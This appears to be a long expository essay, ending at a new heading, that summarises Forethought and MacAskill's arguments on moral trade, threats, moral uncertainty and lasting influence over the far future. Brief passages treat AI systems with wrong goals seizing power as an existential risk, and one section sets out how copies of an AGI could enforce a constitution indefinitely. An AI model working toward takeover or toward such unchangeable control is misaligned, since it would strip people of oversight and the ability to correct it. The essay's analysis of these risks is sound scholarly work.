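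*Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a more promising kind of cooperation, in which people fund something that all of them value a little. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with a good that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. If they act alone, each person creates simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

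Each person would do better still by keeping their galaxy for simulations while everybody else contributes, which gets them about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, so Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping institutions that can make everyone contribute. Purely voluntary contracts look difficult even with advanced technology, since people might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, leaving them no reason to contribute. Forethought also suggests "evidential cooperation in large worlds", in which you treat your own choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. That would remove the incentive to leave contributing to others, but only for people who accept this reasoning.

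In the example, everyone should spend everything on the shared good if more than a thousand people cooperate, and everything on themselves if fewer do. This abrupt switch could push surviving futures towards two extremes, in line with Dichotomy, but which extreme they reached would depend on people's ability to coordinate. The result also depends on the example's linear preferences. People who always spend a fixed fraction of their budget on shared goods would not spend more when cooperation made those goods cheaper. A good that everyone wants may also be worthless or bad.

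### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that the exchange doesn't make the world worse.

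Even a few threats that people carry out could cost a great deal, because a threat works best when it involves whatever the victim considers worst. MacAskill considers a case in which executed threats use 1% of all resources. If t is the share of resources that people use to produce the worst possible harms, w is how heavily a unit of bads weighs against a unit of goods, and everything else goes to the best uses, the future is worth

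V = (1 − t) − wt

| Weight of bads compared with goods (w) | Value if t is 1% | Share that would remove half the value | Share that would remove all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |

If the weight w is between 4 and 10, the range MacAskill favours, threats on this scale would leave a near-perfect future mostly great. A divided future would contain less value to begin with. In the model with 10,000 groups, the optimisers produce a total of only 0.10, so if w is 10, executed threats that use 1% of resources would cancel out everything they achieve.

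The people with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Existing laws ban blackmail and threats of violence, but they allow Bob to press Alice for money by saying that he will be sad if she refuses, even if that distresses her. Forethought isn't confident that groups with different values could agree on a stable legal system that prevented the most destructive threats. Little has been published on the problem, partly because drawing attention to threats may make them more likely, and Forethought has not studied it in depth.

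### Who takes part in the bargain, and when

Trade can't help if nobody with the right values has resources to trade. According to *The value of moral diversity*, concentrated power probably means that fewer value systems shape the future. Suppose one powerful person in a thousand would, on reflection, adopt and pursue the correct values. If ten people share power equally, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1%. With a thousand people, it is 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost 100%.

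Without trade, the expected share of resources that goes to the correct values is 0.1%, whatever the size of the group. As Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out, widening the group matters if one person with the correct values can get a great deal from the rest through trade. The paper builds simple models of how many value systems should share power, but its results depend heavily on guesses, especially about how many people would reach the correct values on reflection. Forethought suspects that the best amount of diversity is greater than the models suggest.

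Collective decisions can also close off the best futures. A majority may ban something that it values little but a minority values greatly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could regard as a ban on the best goods that money can buy. People may also vote to show loyalty to their social group, whatever they think of the proposal. A procedure that gives people what they want can produce very different results from one that combines their best judgements about what is right.

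People who are not yet rich might accept a bargain that guaranteed them comfort and security, because they want those things most. Once they are extremely rich, they will want more of whatever they never tire of and will be much harder to satisfy. People today also don't know what they would value after long reflection, which may make them more willing to commit to a fair process. These are reasons to settle some terms early, although doing so could make present mistakes permanent.

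### Divided futures when value has a ceiling

On a bounded view, a tiny share of resources may be enough for a great future. If a hundred star systems like Common-sense utopia are worth 0.99, as in the earlier example, a group that controls a hundred of the 10²² reachable stars could bring the future to that value by itself. If the other groups produced nothing good or bad, nearly every division that included such a group would be near-best, and Dichotomy would still hold.

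The result changes if other groups produce things of negative value. The critic who raised the averaging objection doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, since people could choose to end such lives, but he made an exception for suffering created to threaten altruists. The table gives Forethought's overall judgements, assuming that some people hold the correct view and can trade.

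| Correct view | If nobody carries out threats | If executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling; goods and bads added jointly; bads don't weigh heavily | Mostly great is likely | Mostly great is still likely |
| Ceiling; goods and bads added jointly; bads weigh heavily | Mostly great is likely | Mostly great is unlikely |
| Ceiling; goods and bads added separately | Mostly great is likely | At most zero if there is a matching floor, and probably negative if there is none |
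| Linear | Mostly great is unlikely, unless the best use also suits other views | Uncertain at best, and unlikely if bads weigh heavily |

Small shifts in influence can matter enormously even on views that add goods and bads jointly, because of scale tipping. Suppose optimisers hold 10.1% of the resources, groups that produce bads hold 1%, the rest produce nothing, and bads weigh ten times as much as goods. The goods then exceed the bads by the equivalent of 0.1% of all resources, or about 10¹⁹ star systems, which puts the future's value almost at its ceiling. If the optimisers' share falls to 9.9%, the bads exceed the goods by the same amount, and the future is far worse than extinction.

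## What the distribution looks like under moral uncertainty

Whether surviving futures form two peaks depends partly on unsettled moral questions, such as whether value has a ceiling and how good the best uses of resources could be. Forethought thinks this uncertainty mostly counts against Dichotomy. If you don't know which of several distributions of value is right, your forecast should be their average, weighted by your confidence in each. Averaging a two-peaked distribution with a spread-out one fills in the gap between the peaks.

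Suppose you are equally confident in two accounts of the future. The two-peaked account puts half the probability near 0 and half near 1, while the spread-out account makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Your combined forecast puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If you were 90% confident in the two-peaked account, your combined forecast would still put 8% in that range.

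### Why the simple average can mislead

Forethought itself calls this argument too quick because it assumes that a value of 1 means the same thing on both accounts. Suppose the two accounts come from different moral views, and the best futures are a thousand times better on the two-peaked view than on the spread-out one. On a common scale, every future on the spread-out view lies between 0 and 0.001. The combined forecast has 75% of its probability near 0 and 25% near 1, so it has two peaks after all.

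The difference affects what you should do. Suppose you can either cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point or improve every surviving future by 0.02 on the spread-out view's scale. The improvement makes no difference on the two-peaked view. In the table, one unit is the value of the best future on the spread-out view.

| | Cutting the risk | Improving the future |
|---|---|---|
| Equal confidence, equal stakes | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
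| Equal confidence, stakes 1,000 times higher on the two-peaked view | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% confidence in the two-peaked view, stakes 1,000 times higher on it | 0.105 | 0.020 |

In the last row, you are almost certain that futures are spread out, and yet cutting the risk is about five times better.

Different moral views don't come with a common unit for measuring how good an outcome is. Uncertainty about facts doesn't raise this problem. If you hold a single moral view but don't know whether societies will converge, you can still measure every possible outcome in the same units.

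### Why moral views have no common unit

Rankings of gambles measure value only within a single moral view. Multiplying all of a view's values by a thousand wouldn't change how it ranks any pair of gambles, so two views' rankings alone can't show whether one view's unit of value is larger than the other's.

A natural-looking choice of unit for comparing moral theories can have absurd results. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) discusses Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of total wellbeing counts the same as one unit of average wellbeing, you should adopt the policy unless you are more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

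MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think some philosophers go too far in concluding that people can never, or almost never, compare stakes across moral theories. Most people understand the claim that killing animals is much more wrong if animals have rights than if they don't. That claim compares two moral views, and the comparison seems obvious because the views differ on only one point.

### Five ways to set the scale

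Forethought considers five methods, each of which assumes that all moral views agree on the size of one quantity. "Possible" here means physically possible with the resources humanity could reach. The last two columns show whether, under each method, the best futures have more value on the views that might support Dichotomy than on rival views.

| Method | What all views agree on | Better if value has a low ceiling? | Better if the best uses far surpass the rest? |
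|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The gap between the best and worst possible futures | No | No |
| Best to zero | The gap between the best possible future and one of no value | No | No |
| Worst to zero | The gap between the worst possible future and one of no value | No | No |
| Variance | How widely value varies across outcomes | No | Yes |
| One fixed difference | For example, how much worse the world is if you stub your toe | No | Yes |

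The best futures are therefore at most as good on a view with a low ceiling as on a linear view, and often much worse. If bads have no floor, for instance, the worst future is so bad that the range method shrinks everything else on that view to almost nothing.

Some methods favour the extremity thesis, on which the best uses of resources are worth over a thousand times as much as ordinary ones, more than others do. The narrowest and widest of the three log-normal distributions compared earlier illustrate this, assuming for simplicity that each future puts all its resources to a single use. If the views behind them agree on the value of the median use, the best use is worth about 1,700 times as much on the wide distribution as on the narrow one. If they agree on the variance, it is worth only three or four times as much. Both methods favour the extremity thesis, but only the first does so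 overwhelmingly.

Forethought also considers an argument that the stakes are higher if societies converge. On this argument, a failure to converge would show that there is no objective moral truth, and without one, how people use the cosmos would matter much less. Forethought finds the second step hard to assess but rejects the first, because powerful people could ignore an objective moral truth. The stakes would then be high in many futures without convergence too, and those futures would still fill in the middle of the distribution.

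### Two policies under three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example to show how much depends on the scale. In it, someone is equally confident in three views: that value is linear in resources, that it has both a ceiling and a floor, and that it has a ceiling but no floor. The numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
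| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If all three views put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, Common-sense utopia has an average value of 1.6001 ÷ 3, or about 0.533. That makes it as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, slightly more than their table implies.

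They compare two policies. The safety-focused policy offers a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused policy offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the policies score as follows:

| Policy | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
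|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The upside-focused policy looks far worse than extinction, almost entirely because of one cell, a 10% chance of an outcome worth −10,000. Even with only about 0.02% confidence in the view with a ceiling and no floor, and the rest divided equally between the other two views, that cell would make the safety-focused policy better.

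The next table applies other scales to the same example. The units differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the value of Common-sense utopia as a share of the best feasible future, after averaging over the three views.

| Scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best to zero | **0.53** | −333 | 53% |
| Range | 0.137 | **0.167** | 40% |
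| Worst to zero | 0.27 | **0.37** | 40% |
| Variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | **0.46** | 38% |
| Variance, best future at 10% and worst at 0.1% | **0.68** | 0.09 | 34% |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | **1,667** | 0.03% |

The conclusion about variance depends on the probability assigned to each outcome. In the first variance row, every outcome has a probability of 25%. In the second, Common-sense utopia has a probability of 50% and extinction 39.9%. Under their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safety-focused policy only slightly more attractive than the other.

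Pairwise comparison means finding something that is equally good or bad on two views. On both the linear view and the view with only a ceiling, each additional bad makes the world worse by the same amount, so Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. Reaching the ceiling seems to be equally good on the two views that have one. Combining these comparisons multiplies every value on the linear view by 10,000. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others, but the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the others.

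Common-sense utopia is therefore mostly great on only one of these scales, and on pairwise comparison it is hardly better than extinction. Two people who agree on all the facts and have the same confidence in each moral view could still disagree about whether great futures are common if they use different scales.

### Choosing between the scales

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the range, best-to-zero and worst-to-zero methods because their results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using one of these methods would then have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was in everyday choices, such as whether to save a group of people. It seems absurd that discovering more space should make a view that values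 space almost irrelevant to those choices.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend normalising by variance as the best way to give every theory "equal say". They prefer to measure variance across all the choices a person might face, using the probabilities the person should assign before learning anything about the world. Measuring it separately within each choice can lead people to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

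If we use prior probabilities, evidence about the size of the universe also doesn't change a theory's weight. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in a note that someone who knew nothing about the world would have to consider universes where far more value is possible than in this one, perhaps infinitely more. Most of the linear view's influence would then go to decisions in those universes, leaving very little for decisions here.

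*Moral Uncertainty* raises a different objection to every method that uses only the overall pattern of a theory's values. If two forms of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count, it seems obvious that they give a human life the same value. Suppose a world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals that each count half as much as a human raises it to 500 on the theory that includes animals. The range method shrinks that 500 to 100 so that the two theories have equal ranges. The 100 humans are then worth only 20 on the theory that includes animals, but still 100 on the other.

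Pairwise comparison avoids this mistake because it starts from what the theories have in common. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends a similar approach for groups of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison. Pairwise comparison works well when two theories differ on one clear point, but it is less secure when there are several ways to identify what they share. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the disvalue of suffering as common ground between the linear view and the view with a ceiling and no floor. Someone could instead treat the value of the best feasible future as the common ground, which would bring back the best-to-zero scale and its opposite verdict.

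Another response is to avoid comparing stakes. You could follow the theory you are most confident in, but in this example you are equally confident in all three. You could let the majority decide, which would favour the safety-focused policy, since it is better on both views with a ceiling. But Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that, over a series of choices, methods which avoid comparing value across theories, including variance, can recommend options that are worse in expectation than the alternatives on every theory you find at all plausible.

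### When higher stakes earn more weight

Forethought's main objection to defending Dichotomy through the extremity thesis is that the same reasoning applies to ever more extreme views. If you give more weight to a view on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times as good as ordinary ones, because so much is at stake if it is true, you should also consider views on which they are a hundred thousand times as good, ten million times as good, and so on. Forethought thinks it would be irrational to have a hundred times less confidence in each view than in the one before.

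For example, let each step multiply the stakes by 100 and divide your confidence by 10:

| How much better the best uses are | Confidence | Stakes × confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 times | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10,000,000 times | 0.09% | 9,000 |

Each view matters ten times as much as the one above it, even though you are 90% confident that the first is correct. The total grows without limit, so the expected value of the best use is infinite. The St Petersburg game has the same problem. Philosophers call a way of making decisions fanatical if tiny chances of enormous stakes can dominate it.

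The problem extends beyond views about the best uses of resources. Baker (2024) points out in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that every moral theory has "amplified" versions, on which the same acts are right for the same reasons but everything matters a thousand or a billion times more. An amplified theory has the same implications as the original in every case, so thinking about cases can't show which of them is true. Views on which futures are spread out also have amplified versions, so amplification doesn't favour Dichotomy in particular.

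Infinite stakes are an even worse problem for maximising expected value. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which favours lying, and 1% confident in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The lie therefore has an expected value of minus infinity, which seems to rule it out. But Doug should also have a little confidence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so not lying has an expected value of minus infinity too. If every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, expected value is undefined and can't guide the choice.

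MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty. For example, you can't rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only people who go to church. They expect the best solution for uncertainty about facts to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. A standard solution limits how much any outcome can matter to a decision-maker, but you can't be certain that every plausible moral theory has such a limit. If you have some confidence in a theory without one, it can still dominate your decision.

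Baker accepts that statistical methods such as variance prevent fanaticism, whereas Forethought includes variance among the scales that lead to it. Each is partly right. An outcome with probability *p* can't be more than √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 100 if *p* is one in 10,000. Giving all views the same variance therefore limits how good such an outcome can be, however extreme the view. The limit rises to about 1,000 for a probability of one in a million, so more extreme views can still gain weight if their best futures are also rarer. But a future that rare adds little to expected value unless someone can make it much more likely. The fanaticism objection is strongest against making views agree on one fixed difference, which sets no such limit.

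Baker thinks this protection is not worth having, because it ignores real differences in what is at stake. He imagines someone equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding account of duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion that advises people to take it easy. Giving the two theories equal variance gives them equal influence, but the person should surely spend much more on helping the poor than on bowling.

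### Whether the objection reaches linear views

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that under moral uncertainty, linear views should count for more than views with a ceiling, at least in choices between options that are all better than extinction. They reach this conclusion because, on both variance and pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view. Forethought's objection applies here too. If it is a mistake to give the extremity thesis extra weight because its best futures are so good, it is hard to see why linear views should get extra weight for the same reason.

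Pairwise comparison is especially prone to letting the linear view dominate. The example uses a figure of 10,000, but humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. With that number, someone with only one-in-a-billion confidence in the linear view should still let it decide almost every choice that carries no risk of dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, and those views would gain even more weight on this scale.

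The objection doesn't affect the case that linear views are plausible in themselves. Someone could distrust all arguments from high stakes and still be mostly confident in a linear view, because the alternatives violate stochastic dominance or imply scale tipping. How much confidence in linear views it takes to stop Common-sense utopia from being mostly great on average depends on the scale. On the best-to-zero scale, if Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on every view with a ceiling and almost nothing on a linear one, it takes more than 37.5%.

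## Whether changes short of catastrophe would last

Someone can accept that futures in which humanity survives range from dreadful to superb and still put survival first, if they think nobody alive today can affect which of those futures comes about. On this view, wars, revolutions and new moral ideas change the next few centuries, but later events disrupt their effects until none can be predicted. Extinction is the exception because it is permanent. The argument doesn't need Dichotomy, since it concerns how long people's influence lasts, not how the values of futures are distributed.

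MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues against the idea that the effects of actions "wash out" over time. An action's effects wash out by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of anything later. A chance meeting may change who is born, and so who lives in every later generation, but its effects still wash out in this sense if nobody can say beforehand whether the far future will be better for it.

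### What the washing-out view would justify

In the 2026 paper, Forethought calls this view persistence skepticism and points out that it supports Max-PS, the rule of maximising the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives, rather than the broader Maxipok. A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, but civilisation survives it, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent one.

The two rules also rank risks differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century that AI systems with the wrong goals take power, and a 0.5% chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation. If the two are equally easy to reduce, Maxipok favours work on AI. Max-PS favours work on the pandemic, because AI systems that killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation, which would have originated with humans. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk in *The Precipice*, so people who adopted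 Max-PS would have to drop one of the main priorities in the field of existential risk.

Most people who worry about an AI takeover think that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than a human one. MacAskill replies that this is a judgement about the quality of a surviving civilisation. Anyone who makes it has accepted that an event this century can predictably change how good the far future is, and needs a reason to deny the same of, say, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world. One possible reason is that a person could have good grounds for expecting an AI's goals to be worthless but no idea which country's dominance would turn out better after a million years. Anyone who gives this reason, however, has to drop the general claim that only extinction has predictable effects and judge each case on its own evidence.

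### Whether extinction is really the exception

Preventing human extinction may also do less for the far future than the washing-out view assumes. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50% and independent, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point then raises the chance of any civilisation existing here by a quarter of a point. If a replacement would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction has 75% less value than it would if nobody could replace humanity.

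If the civilisations that replaced ours were on average more than a third better, human extinction would improve the long-term future. So the case for preventing extinction also depends on a judgement about how good the replacements would be. The 75% chance of replacement is probably too high for some disasters because, as MacAskill notes, whatever could end intelligent life on Earth might also ruin the planet for its successors.

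In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He argues this partly on the grounds that every action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which swamp any finite effect in expected value calculations, and partly on the grounds that people are clueless about the very distant future. He thinks we can't justifiably say even that nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones on that timescale. If he is right, the long-term arguments for survival and for improving the future both fail, and people have to defend these goals on nearer-term grounds.

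Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models a milder doubt. An altruist receives signals about the value of a near-term project and a long-term one, and the signals get noisier the further ahead they reach. Suppose the altruist initially expects the long-term project to have no net effect, and a signal suggests a gain of 1,000 units. If the variance of the noise is 9,999 times the variance of the initial estimate, the standard Bayesian formula gives an expected gain of only 0.1 units, so a certain near-term gain of one unit would be better.

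How fast the noise in long-term predictions grows depends on whether the world keeps changing. If civilisation becomes stable in 2100, predicting its state a million years later is only slightly harder than predicting its state in 2100.

### Why the future might change less than the past

Lock-in is entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. This includes states that people could leave but won't, such as a regime whose ruler could change it but never wants to.

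MacAskill prefers to ask whether an effect could easily have failed to happen, whether it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether it predictably changes the value of the future. Effects that meet all three conditions are roughly the lasting changes of trajectory that Beckstead had in mind.

The main evidence that such changes would not last is that societies have always changed. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, could remove most of the causes of past change.

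| What has disrupted past regimes and values | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or an end to biological ageing |
| Children reject their parents' values | Control over the preferences of new people and AI systems |
| People change their minds | Technology for fixing one's own beliefs and preferences |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | AI systems that enforce the original rules |
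| New inventions upset the balance of power | A point at which people have invented nearly everything possible |
| Leaders make mistakes, and disasters strike | Much better prediction and planning |
| Rivals conquer or outcompete | One dominant power, or territory that is easy to defend |

Values could become permanent even without a dictator. If parents and engineers can choose what new minds will care about, each generation may pass on the morality of its day unchanged. Someone might also choose a preference that protects itself, such as a desire to obey a religious teacher and to keep that desire. A dictator with the same technology wouldn't need to rule by terror, because the subjects would sincerely approve of the regime.

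### Rules enforced by copies of an AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a dominant power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. As MacAskill retells it, there are four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give it the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
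3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, reload the original from storage and have it check that they still pursue the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

A single country could use AI to lock in a constitution within its borders, and two countries could lock in a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. This depends mostly on whether engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend. If they can't, copies of the AI will preserve a different goal. That would still be lock-in, but the people who wrote the constitution wouldn't have chosen the result.

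### Star systems that are hard to conquer

Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent, even if nobody planned it. MacAskill isn't confident, but he thinks a group holding a star system could more likely than not defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to move resources across light-years while the defender watched them coming. Its information about targets would be years old, and the defender could keep moving them at random. Dust spread around the system would cause violent explosions when it hit ships travelling close to the speed of light. The defender could also threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

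The first division of the stars could be permanent, apart from later trades and gifts. An auction, for example, would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could start soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, fast craft to every star in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy.

On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them, so the argument for permanent borders holds only if defence keeps its advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can be. Permanent borders also don't imply permanent values, and MacAskill accepts that ideas could still spread between groups. The initial division of territory would matter most if the owners' values were stable too.

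### How short-lived power could become permanent

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people will live indefinitely once medicine adds to their life expectancy faster than they age.

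Whether such a regime lasts depends on how quickly the danger of losing power falls. If h(t) is the risk of collapse per year at time t, the chance of surviving to time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total, which requires the yearly risk to eventually fall faster than 1/t. The table applies the formula to three regimes that each have a 5% chance of collapsing in their first 10 years. In the last two rows, each period is twice as long as the one before.

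| Risk of collapse | In power after 1,000 years | After a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | 0.6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 5% in every period | 71% | 43% | 26% |
| Halves from each period to the next | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The regime in the middle row is certain to fall eventually, but it has about one chance in four of lasting a billion years. It therefore matters whether rulers can use each period of security to make the next one longer. Many regimes have failed to do this. The Khmer Rouge, for example, took Cambodia in 1975, abolished religion, purged their own party, and lost power in 1979. MacAskill argues that future rulers would have tools that no earlier regime had.

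On this account, the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the far future if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds its constitutional ideals into the institutions that follow.

### New concepts and random drift

An AI that never changes its goal will still learn about the world, and what it learns may change what the goal means. Suppose a constitution requires it to protect the life of every person, and engineers later create minds that copy themselves, merge, or pause for a thousand years. The AI has to decide whether a merger kills anyone and how many persons a million copies make. Reloading the original version of the AI doesn't settle such questions. The original can't understand the dispute without the new knowledge, and once it has that knowledge it faces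 the same choice as the later version.

MacAskill partly anticipates this by counting values that include rules for their own revision among those that persist. Two constitutions could both change a great deal and still lead to predictably different outcomes. Surprises may also become rarer once people have discovered most of what there is to know. But if early discoveries can push the interpretation of a constitution in almost any direction, its text will survive while its predictable effect on the value of the future disappears.

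Agents that sometimes act at random raise another difficulty. Suppose civilisation is either liberal or authoritarian, and has a one-in-a-million chance of switching each century. After a billion years, its starting point makes practically no difference to which form it has. If the chance of switching is one in a billion, 98% of the initial difference remains after a billion years, but practically none after a trillion. With any constant chance of leaving each state, however small, the starting point eventually makes practically no difference.

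Error correction can make it extremely unlikely that random errors change a decision. If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random error and five copies decide by majority vote, the chance that most of them err is about one in a hundred million. That holds only if the errors are independent, and identical copies would share any flaw in their goal or reasoning. So lock-in could plausibly survive random mistakes for a very long time, but a shared misunderstanding is harder to rule out.

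### Evidence from history

Some past changes have lasted for thousands of years. The geneticist David Reich found that at least some groups within India's caste system must have intermarried with their neighbours at a rate below 1% for several millennia. Groups in the same village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do.

Other entrenched customs have given way within a few generations. Fabian Drixler's history *Mabiki* estimates that in eighteenth-century eastern Japan, perhaps one life in three ended in infanticide, and many villages accepted this as normal. Local governments then paid poor parents to raise their children and made most women report their pregnancies. By 1850 a typical couple raised four or five children.

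Economists have also found long-lasting effects. Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a system of forced mining labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), she estimated that it lowers household consumption in the affected districts today by about 25%. But Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) gives reason to distrust much of this literature. Neighbouring places resemble each other, which makes chance patterns on a map look like strong evidence. Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and found that, in most of them, random data in which neighbouring places were similar often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did.

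MacAskill believes that the past contains many lasting and predictable effects, such as those of early inventions, which he says made all later generations richer. The example is doubtful for most of history, because before the Industrial Revolution population usually grew until it had absorbed any gain in output. An invention therefore mostly led to more people at about the same standard of living, and whether that made later centuries better depends on population ethics.

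None of this evidence covers a long enough time. Three thousand years is 0.0003% of a billion years, and a custom that lasted that long could still disappear without a trace. Historical persistence therefore adds little to the case for lasting influence, which depends on the new technologies.

### How likely lock-in is this century

Forethought considers lock-in this century reasonably likely, and "at least as likely as extinction". In a related estimate, MacAskill's essay puts the fall in the variance of the future's value this century at about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Both estimates rest on a chain of judgements rather than a model, starting with the arrival of AGI. MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus, as of August 2025, that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI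 questions showed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

MacAskill also thinks AGI would more likely than not set off explosive technological progress. In the online summary *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead as a result, and its leaders to want surveillance and other controls to cope with new weapons and ideologies. If they could also live indefinitely, self-interest alone would give them a reason to stay in power.

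MacAskill argues that people would use such control because they have often tried to exert it. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissident Christian sect, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. These cases show that the motive is common, but the English one also shows how easily a successor could reverse such changes.

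Holden Karnofsky, who argued on his blog Cold Takes that this could be the most important century in history, was less sure of this part of the argument. He listed lock-in among the weak points of his case and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", though he still found lock-in plausible. Finnveden and his co-authors later answered part of that worry by describing how lock-in could happen.

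The claim that lock-in is "at least as likely as extinction" is also modest if extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction this century at 1% could accept the claim by putting lock-in at 1% too, which leaves a 98% chance that nothing becomes permanent. Influencing lock-in would offer as much opportunity as preventing extinction only if people could also change what becomes permanent and tell in advance which changes would be improvements. The mechanisms that could make an arrangement last don't show whether people today could choose a better one.

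## Improving futures compared with securing survival

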